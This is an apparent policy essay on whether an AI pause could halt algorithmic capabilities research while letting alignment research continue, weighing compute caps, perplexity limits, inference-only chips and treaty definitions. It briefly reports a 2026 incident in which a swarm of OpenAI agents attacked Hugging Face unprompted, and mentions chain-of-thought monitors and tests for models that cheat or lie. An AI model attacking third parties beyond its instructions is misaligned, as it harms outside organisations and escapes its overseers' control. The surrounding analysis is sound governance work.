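# Can an AI pause stop algorithmic capabilities research while alignment research continues?

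## What would be paused and what would continue

An AI pause is a halt, by law or agreement, to some of the work that makes AI systems more capable. The narrowest proposals would stop only the largest training runs. Others would also stop research into better training methods, since these let developers build stronger systems with the same chips. Advocates generally want AI safety research to continue, because the pause is meant to give that research more time.

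A selective pause would stop algorithmic capabilities research, which is research into methods that make general AI systems more capable, or cheaper to train to a given level of capability. It would permit alignment research, which is research into making AI systems act as intended and detecting when they do not.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to prevent the creation of AI far smarter than people. The treaty would cap the size of training runs and restrict research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. People could keep using today's AI systems, and the halt would last until researchers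 solve the critical problems of alignment.

### Where AI capability comes from

Training a modern AI model means feeding it examples and adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its outputs improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science by international experts, names three inputs to progress: computing power, data and algorithms. Computing power comes from specialised chips, and researchers measure the amount used in a training run in FLOP (one FLOP is one arithmetic operation). Data are the text, images and worked problems from which the model learns. Algorithms include the structure of the network and the rule for adjusting its weights.

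The standard example of an algorithmic improvement is the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. Its main predecessor, the long short-term memory network (LSTM), read a text one word at a time and carried a running summary forward. A transformer relates the words of a passage to one another directly and handles many of them at once, which suits AI chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a developer who kept to the older designs would have needed about 7 times as much computation to do equally well, although the estimate is loose (3.3 to 45.7 times).

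Most improvements are smaller. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online companion to a 2025 book that argues for a halt, lists FlashAttention and mixture of experts. FlashAttention rearranges a calculation to fit the chip better, and mixture of experts runs only part of the network for each word. Many such changes add up between product generations. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of tests.

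*From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that computation per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.5 a year and that spending on hardware grows by a factor of about 2.5. Together, these have increased the computation in the largest training runs about fourfold each year. The paper estimates that "effective compute", meaning physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, grows about tenfold a year, which implies that better algorithms contribute a factor of about 2.5. On those figures, stopping all algorithmic progress but leaving chip purchases alone would slow the growth of effective compute substantially, from tenfold to fourfold a year, but would not stop it.

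### How fast the methods improve

Algorithmic progress occurs when better methods reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If that computation falls by a factor of 3 each year, a result that takes 900 chips now will take 300 in a year and 100 in two years, with the same training time.

The figure of 3 comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, who collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and compared how well each predicted the next word in standard texts. They started from a known regularity, a scaling law, under which prediction error falls as the model and its training data grow:

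error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the amount of data, and the remaining letters are constants that the researchers fit to the results. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow by a fixed percentage each calendar year even when the real model and dataset stay the same size. This growth measures improvement in methods. They estimated that better methods halved the necessary computation every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, efficiency grows by a factor of a little under 3 each year.

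This figure describes the past and covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. It leaves out the later phases, which have mattered so much since 2024. The method also cannot separate better algorithms from better data. The same study attributes 60 to 95% of the improvement over the period to growth in computation and the rest to algorithms.

Several newer estimates run higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 tests into a single scale of capability and asked how much computation successive models needed to reach a given point on it. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) took the cheapest model yet to reach each level of capability and tracked how fast that minimum fell. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho, the lead author of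 both academic estimates, reviews the literature and offers a best guess of his own. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in the field.)

Two experimental studies support lower estimates. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed historical innovations from small models one at a time and measured what each contributed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, paired published recipes from seven years with public datasets from seven years and trained small models on every combination.

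| Estimate | What it covers | Saving in computation per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–6.3×, converted from halving times |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models at the frontier of capability | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025, later training phases included | 16–60× | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× for the next year |
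| Epoch AI | All training, author's best guess | 10× | 2–50× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstruction from small experiments, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | none for the yearly rate |
| Patel and Han | Small pre-training experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |

Over three years, a rate of 2.1 times a year compounds to about 9 times, and a rate of 10 times a year compounds to 1,000 times. Some of this gap arises because the studies measure different things. MIRI's figure is for catching up with a level that somebody has already reached, which a developer can do cheaply by training a small model on the outputs of a large one (distillation). Distillation helps much less with reaching a level that nobody has reached. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* similarly argues that the agreement among three well-known estimates of 3 or 4 times a year is close to a coincidence, because two concern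 the cost of training and one concerns the cost of running a finished model.

The more serious disagreement is over what causes algorithmic progress, which affects what a pause would have to stop. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that most of the gain comes from training data that is cleaner, better chosen and increasingly machine-written, although he thinks changes in algorithms have contributed more of late. Patel and Han's small-scale experiment supports him. Between 2019 and 2025, better data reduced the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. They warn that this does not prove model research hardly mattered, because much of that research went into keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a small experiment cannot measure. If Millidge is right, a rule that covered network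 designs but not the selection and production of training data would miss most of the progress it was meant to stop.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that algorithmic gains depend largely on scale. In their runs, the transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more computation. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimate an advantage of 352 times. They attribute 88% of the gains they can explain (measured in logarithms) to the move to the transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data. Algorithmic progress may therefore come mostly from two discoveries whose benefits increased as training budgets grew. They add that limits on computing power, including regulatory ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially, which would make a separate ban on research less urgent.

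Models with under 30 million weights are thin evidence for so large a claim. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho objects that the extrapolation spans about five orders of magnitude. He also objects that capabilities rose over the past year without much growth in training computation, which better data would explain more easily. He thinks data and scale both play an important role, and is not sure that either alone accounts for the measured rate. Someone designing a pause can conclude little more from this evidence than that the rate is severalfold a year and its cause is disputed.

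### What alignment researchers do

Alignment research covers several loosely related activities. Interpretability researchers try to work out which patterns inside a trained network correspond to which concepts or steps of reasoning. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that researchers can sometimes find such a pattern and switch it on, but most of how the network works remains opaque. Other researchers work on training from feedback, in which people, or a second AI model using written principles, compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model toward the preferred ones.

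Feedback of this kind fails when the judge cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to supervise systems stronger than their overseers, for instance by having two models argue opposite sides before a human judge, or by splitting a task into pieces small enough to check. Evaluations test what a model can do and how it behaves, including whether it cheats on tasks or lies to its users. Theorists study what it would mean for a system to have a goal, or under what conditions it would accept correction, usually with mathematics and without running any model.

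These activities differ in how much they depend on capable models. Theory needs no models, and interpretability can begin with small networks that a university can afford to train, though a small network may not contain the behaviour that worries people, such as planned deception. Training from feedback becomes useful only once a model is capable enough to have behaviour worth correcting. Ho suggests it would plausibly have been wasted on GPT-2, a 2019 model. Oversight experiments need at least one fairly strong model to act as the system being supervised, and an evaluation meant to clear a particular model for release needs that model.

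People who favour slowing down disagree about whether existing models are enough for alignment research. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, thinks they are now very informative. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, but that an extra year or two spent on alignment today could greatly reduce the danger. Scher and colleagues expect the much harder problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, where humanity could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers limited to today's models would learn a lot about those models but might still miss the most important problems. They could not wait for stronger models to study, because the pause is meant to prevent anyone from building them.

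Alignment research also overlaps with the work that a selective pause would stop. Ho counts training from human feedback, a standard example of alignment research, among the software innovations that became important as models grew. Gundlach and colleagues list another standard example, training on AI feedback with written principles, as a "capability-enabling" method, one that makes a model more useful without making its pre-training cheaper.

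### The question in three parts

Whether a selective pause could work depends on three things. The first is whether institutions can tell algorithmic capabilities research from alignment research, both in a written rule and in individual cases, when the same technique can serve both. The second is how much alignment research advances capabilities, an effect known as capability spillover. A few wrong decisions do little harm if the spillover is small, but if it is large, capabilities would keep rising even under a rule that everyone applied correctly. The third is whether publication rules could let alignment results circulate while holding back capability results. Such rules cannot cover what a company never publishes, and *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that a meaningful share of efficiency gains belongs to individual developers.

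The question was mostly theoretical until 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower AI progress. One reason he gives is that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer, because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. His other reason is a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. His plan is milder than a selective pause, since he says explicitly that "pacing" does not mean halting training or technical progress. But it also aims to hold capability back while safety work catches up.

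*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, concludes that holding AI back for more than a few months would probably require some restrictions on research, because a limit on computing power would have to cover smaller and smaller training runs as methods improve. The paper leaves open which research to restrict.

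## Choosing what to restrict: research, computing power or model capability

A government could hold back AI capability without restricting research, either by limiting the computing power used for training or by forbidding models above a measured level of capability. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limits on training, on running finished models and on algorithmic progress as separate powers that authorities may need. It says the need for power over algorithms depends on how capable AI already is. One advantage of avoiding research limits is that an official who counts chips does not have to decide which projects are alignment research.

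A limit on research topics acts on algorithmic progress directly and, if no other limit applied, would let alignment researchers use any chips and train any model that a permitted project needed. But it is hard to enforce. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026) argues that algorithmic progress is significantly harder to restrain than access to chips, because outsiders can less easily monitor or prevent research. (Joe Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes there in a personal capacity.) He still thinks governments need to pay attention to algorithms, because some chips will escape any system of control, and their owners can produce increasingly capable AI as methods improve, at least if they can get the latest ones. That could shorten a pause considerably, especially one between countries that do not trust each other.

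Carlsmith also distinguishes a plain halt, which he calls "red-lighting", from an arrangement that allows alignment research and approves further development once it is safe. He expects the plain halt to be easier to design. Under the second arrangement, countries might have to share algorithms and other trade secrets to approve one another's systems. He warns that if designers start with a plain halt and some development continues despite it, the questions they postponed about safety research could become urgent quite quickly.

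### A cap on training computation

In the MIRI draft treaty, Scher and colleagues propose capping AI training with two thresholds for the total computation in a training run. Training above 10^24 FLOP, the "Strict Threshold", would be illegal. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers would need approval and would be monitored during training. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train without approval.

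An H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40% of that, 1,000 H100s would take about a month to perform 10^24 FLOP, and ten would take about a month to perform 10^22. The upper limit is below the computing power used to train some well-known models. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities and because setting it too high could be disastrous. Governments could change the thresholds during negotiation or afterwards.

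Enforcement would start with the chips. The coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and monitor what each large cluster was doing, beginning with whether it was training a new model or running a finished one (inference).

Under the cap alone, alignment researchers could study any existing model and train small models to see how faults such as deception arise. They could not train a new model at the scale of the leading systems, even for a safety experiment. The treaty's research ban would also rule out projects on forbidden subjects, even those small enough to comply with the cap.

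### How better methods wear down a fixed cap

Because methods and data keep improving, Scher and colleagues expect models at their own threshold to be more capable, "potentially much more", by the time a treaty takes effect. A simple formula gives the size of the effect. If C is the cap and better methods make training g times as efficient each year, then after t years a permitted run is worth

C × g^t

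measured in the computation that today's methods would need for the same result. With C = 10^24, t = 5 and g = 3, this comes to 10^24 × 243, or about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP. With g = 6, it comes to about 7.8 × 10^27.

A government could try to compensate by lowering the cap. To keep permitted models at today's level, it would have to divide the cap by g every year. The table shows the result for four of the published rates of algorithmic progress, with the same assumption about the speed of an H100.

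| Yearly gain g | Worth of a 10^24 FLOP run after five years | Cap needed by then to hold today's level | H100s that could do a run of that size in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 | 9.5 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^23 | about 100 |
| 2.1 | 4.1 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^22 | about 24 |
| 3 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 4.1 × 10^21 | about 4 |
| 6 | 7.8 × 10^27 | 1.3 × 10^20 | one, in four days |

With a threefold gain each year, the cap would fall below MIRI's lower threshold in a little over four years. From then on, a run that needed no approval could match what a run at the legal maximum produces today. *Is a pause enforceable*, a post introducing a paper on verifying AI treaties, asks whether every policy of this kind has a breakdown point, a size of training run too small to police. On these figures, a cap reaches that point within a few years unless g is low.

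The calculation makes three doubtful assumptions: that g stays constant, that gains measured elsewhere apply to runs of about 10^24 FLOP, and that developers use the whole allowance. The lowest rate in the table comes from Patel and Han, whose largest training runs used 10^19 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the cap. Even the rate of 6 may be too low, because developers under the cap would be catching up with models that already exist, and MIRI's own estimate suggests that catching up is much faster. The formula also covers only training, so it leaves out what a model gains from using more computation when it answers.

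The assumption that g is constant matters most, because the pause itself would change g. Researchers who could no longer do large runs would lose their best test of whether a method works at scale. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most past gains depended on scale, progress would slow. But a company forbidden to do large runs would have many idle chips, and if the cap came without limits on research, it could use them for thousands of small experiments. I would not expect g to fall far in that case, at least where the useful discoveries are about training data, which Patel and Han found they could study with little compute.

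Inspectors could use the monitored chips to slow the erosion of a limit on computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that they review training runs for new methods and check the training data for forbidden improvements. These checks would partly restrict research, but they could not stop people from developing and using better methods in a secret data centre.

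### Limiting what models can do

One response to erosion is to limit what the finished model can do, regardless of whether its capabilities come from more chips, better data or a better algorithm. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, takes this approach. Whenever a model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses certain research and development, other developers pause related work, and they resume only after adequate precautions are in place. The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to think of the right tests beforehand.

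Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants a more general measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, proposes that developers compare models by perplexity and build shared limits on it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The model reads a passage it has not seen in training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, and there are N of them, then

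log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to that power, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

OpenAI's figures are log-perplexities. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the correct token a probability of about 37% (a geometric average) and GPT-4 about 40%. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, OpenAI saw transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more abilities to emerge between 0.7 and 0.68, but OpenAI does not know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

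Pachocki proposes that developers commit to a first limit and to a concrete advance in monitoring AI that must be achieved before anyone exceeds that limit. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Further limits might follow. He named neither the first limit nor a date for it, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

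The date could matter a great deal. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) studied the scores that OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A developer would take almost three years to get from 0.76 to 0.70 at the older rate but less than five months at the newer one, which leaves little time to negotiate an industry standard. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation.

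This approach would let alignment researchers train and alter models below the limit and publish what they found. Developers would also have a commercial reason to fund the work, because the limit would rise only with progress in monitoring. But researchers could not study stronger models until then, so the approach would not resolve Scher and colleagues' worry that the hardest problems appear only in such models.

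The larger problem is that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, because it measures the product of pre-training. Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, although the models are almost three years apart. In that time OpenAI added reasoning and greatly improved the later phases of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might have allowed nearly all of that progress.

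Comparing companies is also difficult because their models train on different mixtures of data and divide text into different tokens, both of which affect the score. OpenAI's test text comes from its own codebase, which no competitor would accept as neutral. Patel and Han had the same problem in their experiment. Because they had varied the training data, they could not fairly compare their models by loss on a fixed text, so they used ten fairly easy benchmarks instead. Mowshowitz also reports a worry that part of OpenAI's curve reflects a change in how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A company that wanted a worse score could also game the measure by leaving some code out of the training data.

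Score limits would also be hard to set. Nobody knows the lowest score any predictor could reach, because some of the text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects progress to look slower as models approach that floor, even as each small improvement in score brings a larger jump in ability. Regulators would therefore have to set successive limits closer together without knowing how much closer.

I think perplexity is a useful warning sign but too narrow to be the only limit. Pachocki himself speaks of "perplexity and other measurements". Unlike a cap on computing power, a perplexity limit would account for gains from more efficient use of computation. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from those gains.

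But a capability limit would not restrict algorithmic research, even if capability could be measured perfectly. Methods would keep improving under a perplexity limit, so each year more companies could afford to reach the limit and, if they chose, exceed it. *AI breakout time*, an essay on enforcing a pause, argues that a higher limit would let a defector reach dangerous capability sooner, because existing models already help researchers build their successors.

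### Replacing the chips

The "hardwired pause" is a proposal to make large training runs physically impractical. More than two dozen researchers at universities and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed it in a working paper in October 2026. Three of them, Berkeley professors Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, summarised it in the op-ed *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, which Mint carried in English.

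Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. Training requires operations that inference does not, chiefly those that work out how each weight should change, and an inference-only chip restricts these operations. In the strictest version, the manufacturer builds the structure and weights of one approved model into the circuits. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), from a group that includes the Chinese chip company Cambricon, proposes such a design for a different reason, to save energy. Few buyers now want a chip tied to one model, because a better model soon arrives, but a pause would remove that objection.

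The plan relies on a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A few governments could therefore control what factories produce. But it would take some years for the new chips to replace the old ones, and until then governments would have to find and register nearly all the old chips and verify that they were not being used for training. William Fithian, a statistician and one of the three, told Nautilus that the verification tools are still under development.

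A short pause could use a simpler rule that needs no new hardware. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could require companies to use their computing power only for inference, as a stopgap until measures are in place that let training resume.

For alignment researchers, the hardwired pause is the most restrictive of these plans. They could still test how existing models behave, but they would need the old chips to train a model from feedback or build a small one to study a fault. Some interpretability methods would probably be limited too, because they use the same calculations as training, and researchers may not be able to see or change the inner workings of a model built into a chip.

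As a remedy, Eichengreen and colleagues propose "scientific preserves", internationally governed sites where researchers could still use training-capable chips for declared and transparent work. They do not specify in the op-ed which research would qualify.

### Whether chips alone could hold a pause for a decade

MIRI's researchers think that a lasting pause needs limits on research as well as on computing power. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* likewise proposes separate measures for chips, training runs and algorithms. Eichengreen and colleagues think that a hardwired pause could last "a decade or more" without a ban on any subject of research. They add that this depends on factors such as how fast training becomes more efficient, which they do not quantify, and that efficiency gains could make cheating easier to hide.

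They are confident because frontier training runs are so large. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. According to the op-ed, anyone cheating to go significantly further would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years and would have to disguise the whole operation as ordinary inference. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

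This is persuasive about the first years of a pause. For later years, the erosion formula gives a rough test. Suppose a country hides 1,000 chips and wants to train a model with the equivalent of ten times Astra's training computation, in the same number of months as Astra took. With today's methods it would need a million chips, 1,000 times more than it has. Better methods would close that gap in about 15 years if they multiplied efficiency by 1.57 each year, 9 years if by 2.1, 6 years if by 3 and 4 years if by 6. If the country could hide 10,000 chips, each of these times would be a third shorter.

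So a decade is plausible if the hidden stock is small and training efficiency at most about doubles each year, but not at the middle and higher estimates of past progress. I think a hardwired pause would itself slow that progress more than a cap would, because a cap leaves companies with large numbers of chips on which to try out new methods, while replacing the chips prevents most of those experiments. A country with 1,000 hidden chips would then have to discover better methods itself, with few published results to copy.

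How far the rate would fall depends on what kind of experiment produces the gains. The largest runs in Patel and Han's study would each take about seven hours on a single H100. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that inspectors may never detect someone who trains a small model on one computer. If such small experiments are enough to find better data and methods, progress would continue through a hardwired pause and the decade would be in doubt. If the important gains show up only in large runs, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, the pause would prevent most of them without any law about research. The evidence does not show which is right.

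MIRI's argument is therefore strong against a fixed cap on chips that can still train and weaker against a plan that removes the chips. But the second plan still has the problem of telling alignment research from capabilities research. The preserves would hold some of the last legal machines for training experiments, and people working on better algorithms would want to use them too. If the managers admitted everyone, the preserves would become the main source of the efficiency gains that shorten the pause. If they admitted only alignment researchers, they would need a rule for deciding who qualified, though they would have to apply it only to projects that requested access.

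## Writing a definition that separates the two kinds of research

Managers of a scientific preserve and officials enforcing a general ban would both need a written test for telling alignment research from capabilities research. Article VIII of the MIRI draft treaty is the most detailed attempt so far to write one.

### What Article VIII restricts

Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, described the rule as a ban on AI research itself. The text that MIRI published three months later is narrower. It restricts only research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. There are four categories:

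- better methods for training general-purpose AI systems, if they would significantly increase capability toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computing resources needed
- methods for spreading training over many sites outside monitored facilities, or for evading the limits on training computation
- advances in the manufacture of AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

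Algorithmic capabilities research falls mainly under training methods. The list is not exhaustive, and "significantly" and "dramatically" are not quantified. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues read the rule more broadly, saying it would need to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. That would include a technique that saves 5% of the computation, though few people would call that saving dramatic.

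Scher and colleagues want a broad rule for two reasons besides the steady yearly gains. A single discovery can arrive with little warning and equal about two years of ordinary progress, as they estimate the transformer did. Approaches other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks) might also need so little computing power that limits on chips would not slow them.

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, stays legal as long as it does not advance general cognitive capabilities.

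Officials would do most of the sorting. A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would classify every restricted activity as controlled or banned. Governments would monitor controlled research and let the division review it. They would have to prevent banned research and could not assist, encourage or share it. Forbidden help includes funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing. The list is long so that nobody can evade the rule by splitting a project among countries, for instance when a company in one country hires someone in another to operate chips in a third.

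The division could also redraw the boundaries when circumstances changed or a researcher asked. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the boundary of restricted research at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council's initial members are the United States and China, and either could refuse. This procedure lets the rule keep up with new discoveries, but it could also make a lawful project unlawful overnight. The drafting also has a gap, because Article VIII relies on the amendment procedure in Article III, but Article III does not list Article VIII among the articles open to ordinary technical changes.

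### Where alignment research stands in the treaty

Article VIII of the treaty contains no exemption for alignment research, although Scher and colleagues expect the world to direct resources to it during the pause. They also suggest that one condition for lifting the restrictions could be an alignment field with a years-long record of solving problems. The exemption for applications helps little, because alignment researchers mostly study general-purpose systems.

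The closest provision is in Article IV, which limits training runs. The technical body may authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, even for runs above 10^24 FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* describes the excepted runs as specialised, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". The exception concerns the size of a run and does not permit anyone to develop a restricted method.

Alignment research would therefore be legal only where it fell outside the restricted categories. Theory, most interpretability and most evaluations would probably be allowed. A new method for training general models to behave well might be restricted if it also made them much more capable, regardless of the researcher's intentions.

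Developers could use only techniques on the AI Technique Whitelist in training runs above 10^22 FLOP. Suppose a team invents a training method that makes models more honest, and the method falls within Article VIII. The team would have to persuade the division to class the work as controlled, persuade the technical body to add the method to the whitelist, and get American and Chinese inspectors to approve each run above that threshold. If the division banned the method instead, no university could teach it, even to students of alignment.

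An explicit exemption would remove some of this uncertainty, but its drafters would have to define the exempt research. They could define it by the researcher's purpose, the method or topic, the measured effect on capability, or the resources a project uses.

### Purpose, as in the weapons conventions

A definition by purpose would restrict work intended to make general AI more capable or cheaper, and permit work intended to make it safe. This is appealing because it can permit a technique for one purpose and restrict it for another. For example, a researcher could use a powerful training method to study deception, but a company could not use it to build a better product.

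The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bars member states from developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring germs or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for instance with vaccines, and protective work includes making masks and detectors. A government may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

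The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, works similarly. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include medicine, industry, research and protection against chemical weapons. The convention also bars any country from holding more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous agents, whatever the purpose.

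Both conventions are weaker precedents for banning research than Scher suggests. They prohibit developing, making and keeping weapons, but neither lists research as a prohibited act. His own example, that nobody may simply build a biological weapon, is also about building.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, nominally a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. Its tens of thousands of employees worked on anthrax, smallpox, plague and Marburg virus at dozens of sites. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme only in 1992.

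The exemption for protective work gave the Soviet programme a good cover story, because vaccine and weapons laboratories need many of the same germs, skills and machines. The programme clearly broke the convention's definition, since testing a vaccine does not require tonnes of anthrax. The problem was that the convention had no inspection system, so other governments could not establish what the Soviet laboratories were making or how much.

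A purpose test for AI would have the same weakness and two more. First, inspectors could not limit a training method by quantity, as they can a material measured in tonnes. Once an alignment team has found a better method, anyone who learns it can use it for capabilities as much as they like. Second, motives are harder to tell apart. Scher notes that more powerful AI is directly more dangerous, whereas nuclear weapons have a dangerous purpose that is separate from nuclear energy. Someone who invents a faster optimiser usually has the ordinary commercial aim of making models cheaper. If the law forbade that aim, companies would have a strong reason to describe the same work as safety research, and some would partly believe that description.

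The definition could still borrow one test from the conventions, which permit material only in types and quantities that a peaceful purpose justifies. An inspector can judge this without knowing anyone's intentions. An AI rule could similarly permit a method only if the stated alignment question requires it at the proposed scale. For example, a team studying how feedback teaches a model to flatter its users needs to train models on feedback, but doesn't need to make that training twice as fast.

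The treaty's rule on training avoids the problem of proving intent. Article II presumes that unauthorised development beyond the training limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. This presumption works when there is a numerical limit to exceed, but Article VIII has no such limit.

### Method or topic

Regulators could instead publish a list of subjects. Researchers could look up their project before starting, and inspectors could compare a laboratory's code with the list. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives an example of what an automated code checker might report: "this code implements a novel training algorithm, thus constituting restricted research". The checker would not need information about why anyone wrote the code.

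The treaty already contains much of the list that a definition by method would need. Article II's definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes network designs, optimisers, ways of dividing text into tokens, the selection and generation of data, ways of splitting work among chips, and training algorithms. Article VIII does not use this term, but a drafter who wanted a definition by method could add it there.

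Nuclear secrecy is the main American precedent. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, all data about making atomic weapons became secret as soon as anyone produced it, inside or outside government, unless officials decided otherwise. The courts have not settled whether this "born secret" rule is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that classifying AI research would be a "classic prior restraint", meaning a government order that stops speech in advance. American courts presume such orders unconstitutional, so they might strike down the ban on publishing and teaching even if they upheld the ban on doing the research.

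Encryption is a closer parallel to AI, because it was useful to almost everyone. The United States controlled its export as a munition until 1996. By then banks and online shops depended on the same mathematics that the military wanted to keep from its enemies. A rule based on topic cannot distinguish between such users. It would also fail to distinguish between users of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Capabilities researchers use this method to make models better at mathematics, and alignment researchers use it to make models refuse dangerous requests.

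A list also leaves out whatever its authors did not think of. Scher and colleagues worry that a ban on machine learning alone would push researchers toward new kinds of AI outside the definition, so they leave room to add brain-inspired systems and older logic-based approaches later. Article II has a gap even for today's models. It excludes methods that do not change a model's weights, such as prompting, although the same commentary warns that new prompting methods could make an old model perform much better.

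The whitelist solves this by forbidding anything not yet approved. This guards better against capabilities research but hinders alignment research more, because new alignment methods would also be forbidden until approved.

### Measured effect on capability

A rule based on effects would restrict a project if its results made AI substantially more capable or cheaper to train. This comes closest to the purpose of a pause. Labels and motives don't matter under this rule, so a company gains nothing by calling an optimiser a safety tool, and an alignment researcher can use any method that turns out not to raise capability much. Article VIII seems to aim for something like this, since it uses the words "significantly" and "dramatically".

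Nobody can measure the effect of a discovery until a laboratory has made it, and by then the laboratory knows the method. For a similar reason, Scher and colleagues limit the computation used in training runs. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training.

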